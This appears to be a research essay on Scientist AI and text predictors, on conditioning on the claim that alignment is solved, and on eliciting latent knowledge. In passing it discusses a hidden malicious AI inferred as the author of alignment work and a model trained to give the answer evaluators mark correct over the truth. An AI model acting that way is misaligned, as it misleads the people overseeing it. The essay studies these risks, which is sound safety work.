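Observing that alignment has been solved rules out the novelists, the prompters and the faked headline as explanations. If we instead intervene to make this true, we cut its links to its causes, so we can't use it to infer how anybody solved alignment. An intervention suits questions about consequences, such as what companies would do if alignment were solved. To ask how alignment was solved, we need an observation, because that question is about causes.

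### Which causes to hold fixed

Observing the fact raised the probability of a secret AI from 0.1 to 9 percent, even though nobody faked anything. A true but improbable fact makes each of its likely causes more probable. There is still a probability floor, but it is lower than it was for the headline because only an AI that really solves alignment now counts.

The user could add a second fact, that no secret AI exists. In a text predictor, this would be one more sentence that an AI could have written, but in Scientist AI it rules out the worlds that contain such an AI. Adding it makes the combined conditions only slightly less probable and leaves the researchers as the only cause in the example.

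This works only for causes that the user thinks to exclude. Alignment might also count as solved because an official body set a low standard and declared it met. Bengio and colleagues want the system to keep several readings of an ambiguous statement open, which is sensible for ordinary questions, but conditioning on an improbable statement shifts probability towards looser readings. Suppose the system gives 99 percent probability to a strict reading of "solved" and 1 percent to a loose one. If the statement has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true on the strict reading and a 1 in 2 chance on the loose one, conditioning raises the loose reading's probability to 98 percent. "The method" then most likely means whatever met the low standard.

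A precise definition would help, but writing one may be a large part of the problem. Bengio and colleagues similarly concede that defining the harmful events their system should avoid well enough to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve alignment by itself.

The user could instead intervene on a cause, for example by setting the budget for alignment research to an enormous sum, and ask which methods researchers would find. The publicly announced random draw discussed earlier approximates this in a text, but the model could still assign some probability to somebody having rigged the draw. An intervention rules out that possibility, though it can't guarantee that the research succeeds.

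It also requires the right causal diagram. In Ortega and colleagues' example, if opening a box decided where the prize went, the same intervention would make the prize certain. Bengio and colleagues specify interventions mainly for the system's own published predictions, so that it can forecast their effects without being rewarded in training for causing them. They leave a fully rigorous treatment to later work, and Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating these counterfactuals accurately an open problem.

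Scientist AI's proponents have a good reply to the worry about hidden AIs. A text predictor that infers a malicious author writes what that author would write. Scientist AI can represent the same author as a cause, but it outputs the probability that a statement is true. Bengio and colleagues add that users could find the malicious agent by asking for explanations. The system would also predict that such an agent would do harm, which should make the system's *guardrail*, a check that withholds risky answers, more cautious.

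The second part of this reply is weaker for hypothetical conditions, because an AI that exists only in the imagined world doesn't make an answer riskier in ours. The first part still holds, provided the Predictor evaluates each proposed method accurately. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the component that generates proposals may produce misleading arguments and rely on the Predictor to detect them.

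### Learning what "true" refers to

The discussion so far has assumed that the statement "alignment is solved" represents, inside the system, the fact that alignment is solved. The system has to learn that link from data that mostly record what people said. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the proposal, explains that a model normally needs examples of a variable before anyone can query that variable, but hidden causes have no examples. The proposed solution is to name hidden causes in ordinary language, so that the system can use what it has learned about those words elsewhere.

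*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can't be guaranteed. Friedl and colleagues imagine an AI that answers questions about weather reports. Its developers can check its answers about temperature, rainfall and wind, but they have no record of whether the sun was shining. The AI might learn to give its own best guess about the sun, or it might learn to give whatever answer the developers' evaluation method would mark as correct. Both would earn perfect marks in training. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce the honest version, even with perfect feedback. They say their results also apply to Scientist AI.

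In Scientist AI, the corresponding danger is that "*x* is true" comes to mean "well-informed people would say *x*". Bengio and colleagues reply that a wrong meaning should fit the data worse. The variable has to be consistent across measurements, paraphrases, translations and contradictory claims, and a meaning that fails on any of these needs extra complexity to explain the failure. This argument is convincing for astronomy, because the measured positions of the planets count against a view that nearly every expert once held. It is less convincing for solved alignment, for which no measurements exist. The theorem rules out certainty but leaves open how likely training is to find the right meaning.

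One small experiment supports the idea that a network can learn to infer truth as a hidden cause. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes an artificial world in which each subject has one correct attribute. Every training text names two subjects and their attributes, which are either both correct or both random. If 10 percent of the texts are random and there are 100 attributes, the second attribute is correct about 99.9 percent of the time after a correct first one, and about 1 percent of the time after a wrong one. The network can therefore predict the second attribute better by inferring whether the text is truthful. A weighted sum of the network's internal activity came to separate true texts from false ones, as it does in large language models.

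The truth is unusually easy to find in this experiment because the errors are random and most texts are correct. If all the texts repeated the same wrong attribute, the network could not learn the right one. The link between truth and testimony matters most when texts share an error.

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper reports no experiments and leaves empirical validation to future work. For that validation, it suggests asking about the same claim in both syntaxes, rewording and translating claims, and testing subjects on which the training data contains almost nothing but testimony. The researchers don't plan to build the Predictor from an existing language model, but they say that fine-tuning one on contextualized data could provide evidence about the approach. LawZero says the work is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales.

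Improbable conditions would need a separate test. Bengio and colleagues' accuracy argument covers most queries the system receives in use, and they accept that the system may be overconfident on rare ones. Errors on rare conditions are also hard to correct in training. If *x* has a probability of one in a million, changing P(y | x) from 10 to 90 percent changes the joint probability of *x* and *y* by less than one in a million, so data about how often they occur together would hardly expose the error. Researchers could train a small version of the system on records up to some date, give it surprising facts from the following years as conditions, and compare its answers with what happened.

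### Reading a predictor's latent knowledge

Another way to condition on facts is to keep the text predictor and use the facts it represents internally, such as whether the diamond is really in the vault. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of extracting this information *eliciting latent knowledge*. A solution might let a user condition on alignment being solved instead of on a headline saying so.

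It would also let a prompter check what cause the model had inferred for an output. After the model predicts a brilliant alignment paper, the prompter could find out whether the model attributes it to a human researcher or to a hidden AI, and discard the paper if it's attributed to the AI. This would address what Hubinger and colleagues call a major challenge for their proposal, though it wouldn't make an improbable condition any more probable.

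Hubinger and colleagues chose not to rely on a predictor's latent knowledge because nobody had solved the problem of eliciting it. They agree that anyone who uses a predictor to choose actions would probably need that knowledge, but they ask whether a predictor has other uses that are both safe and competitive without it. This approach limits users to observation conditionals.

Friedl and colleagues' theorem applies to training that depends only on behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that look inside the model. Feng and colleagues' probes are a small step towards such methods, but they detect only what a passage states. Conditioning on a fact would require finding the model's representation of whether the passage is *true*, then changing it so that all the model's other inferences reflect the change.

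Scientist AI is meant to avoid this difficulty by reasoning in explicit statements that people can read. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem, because the Predictor is still a neural network and could have beliefs that do not appear in those statements.
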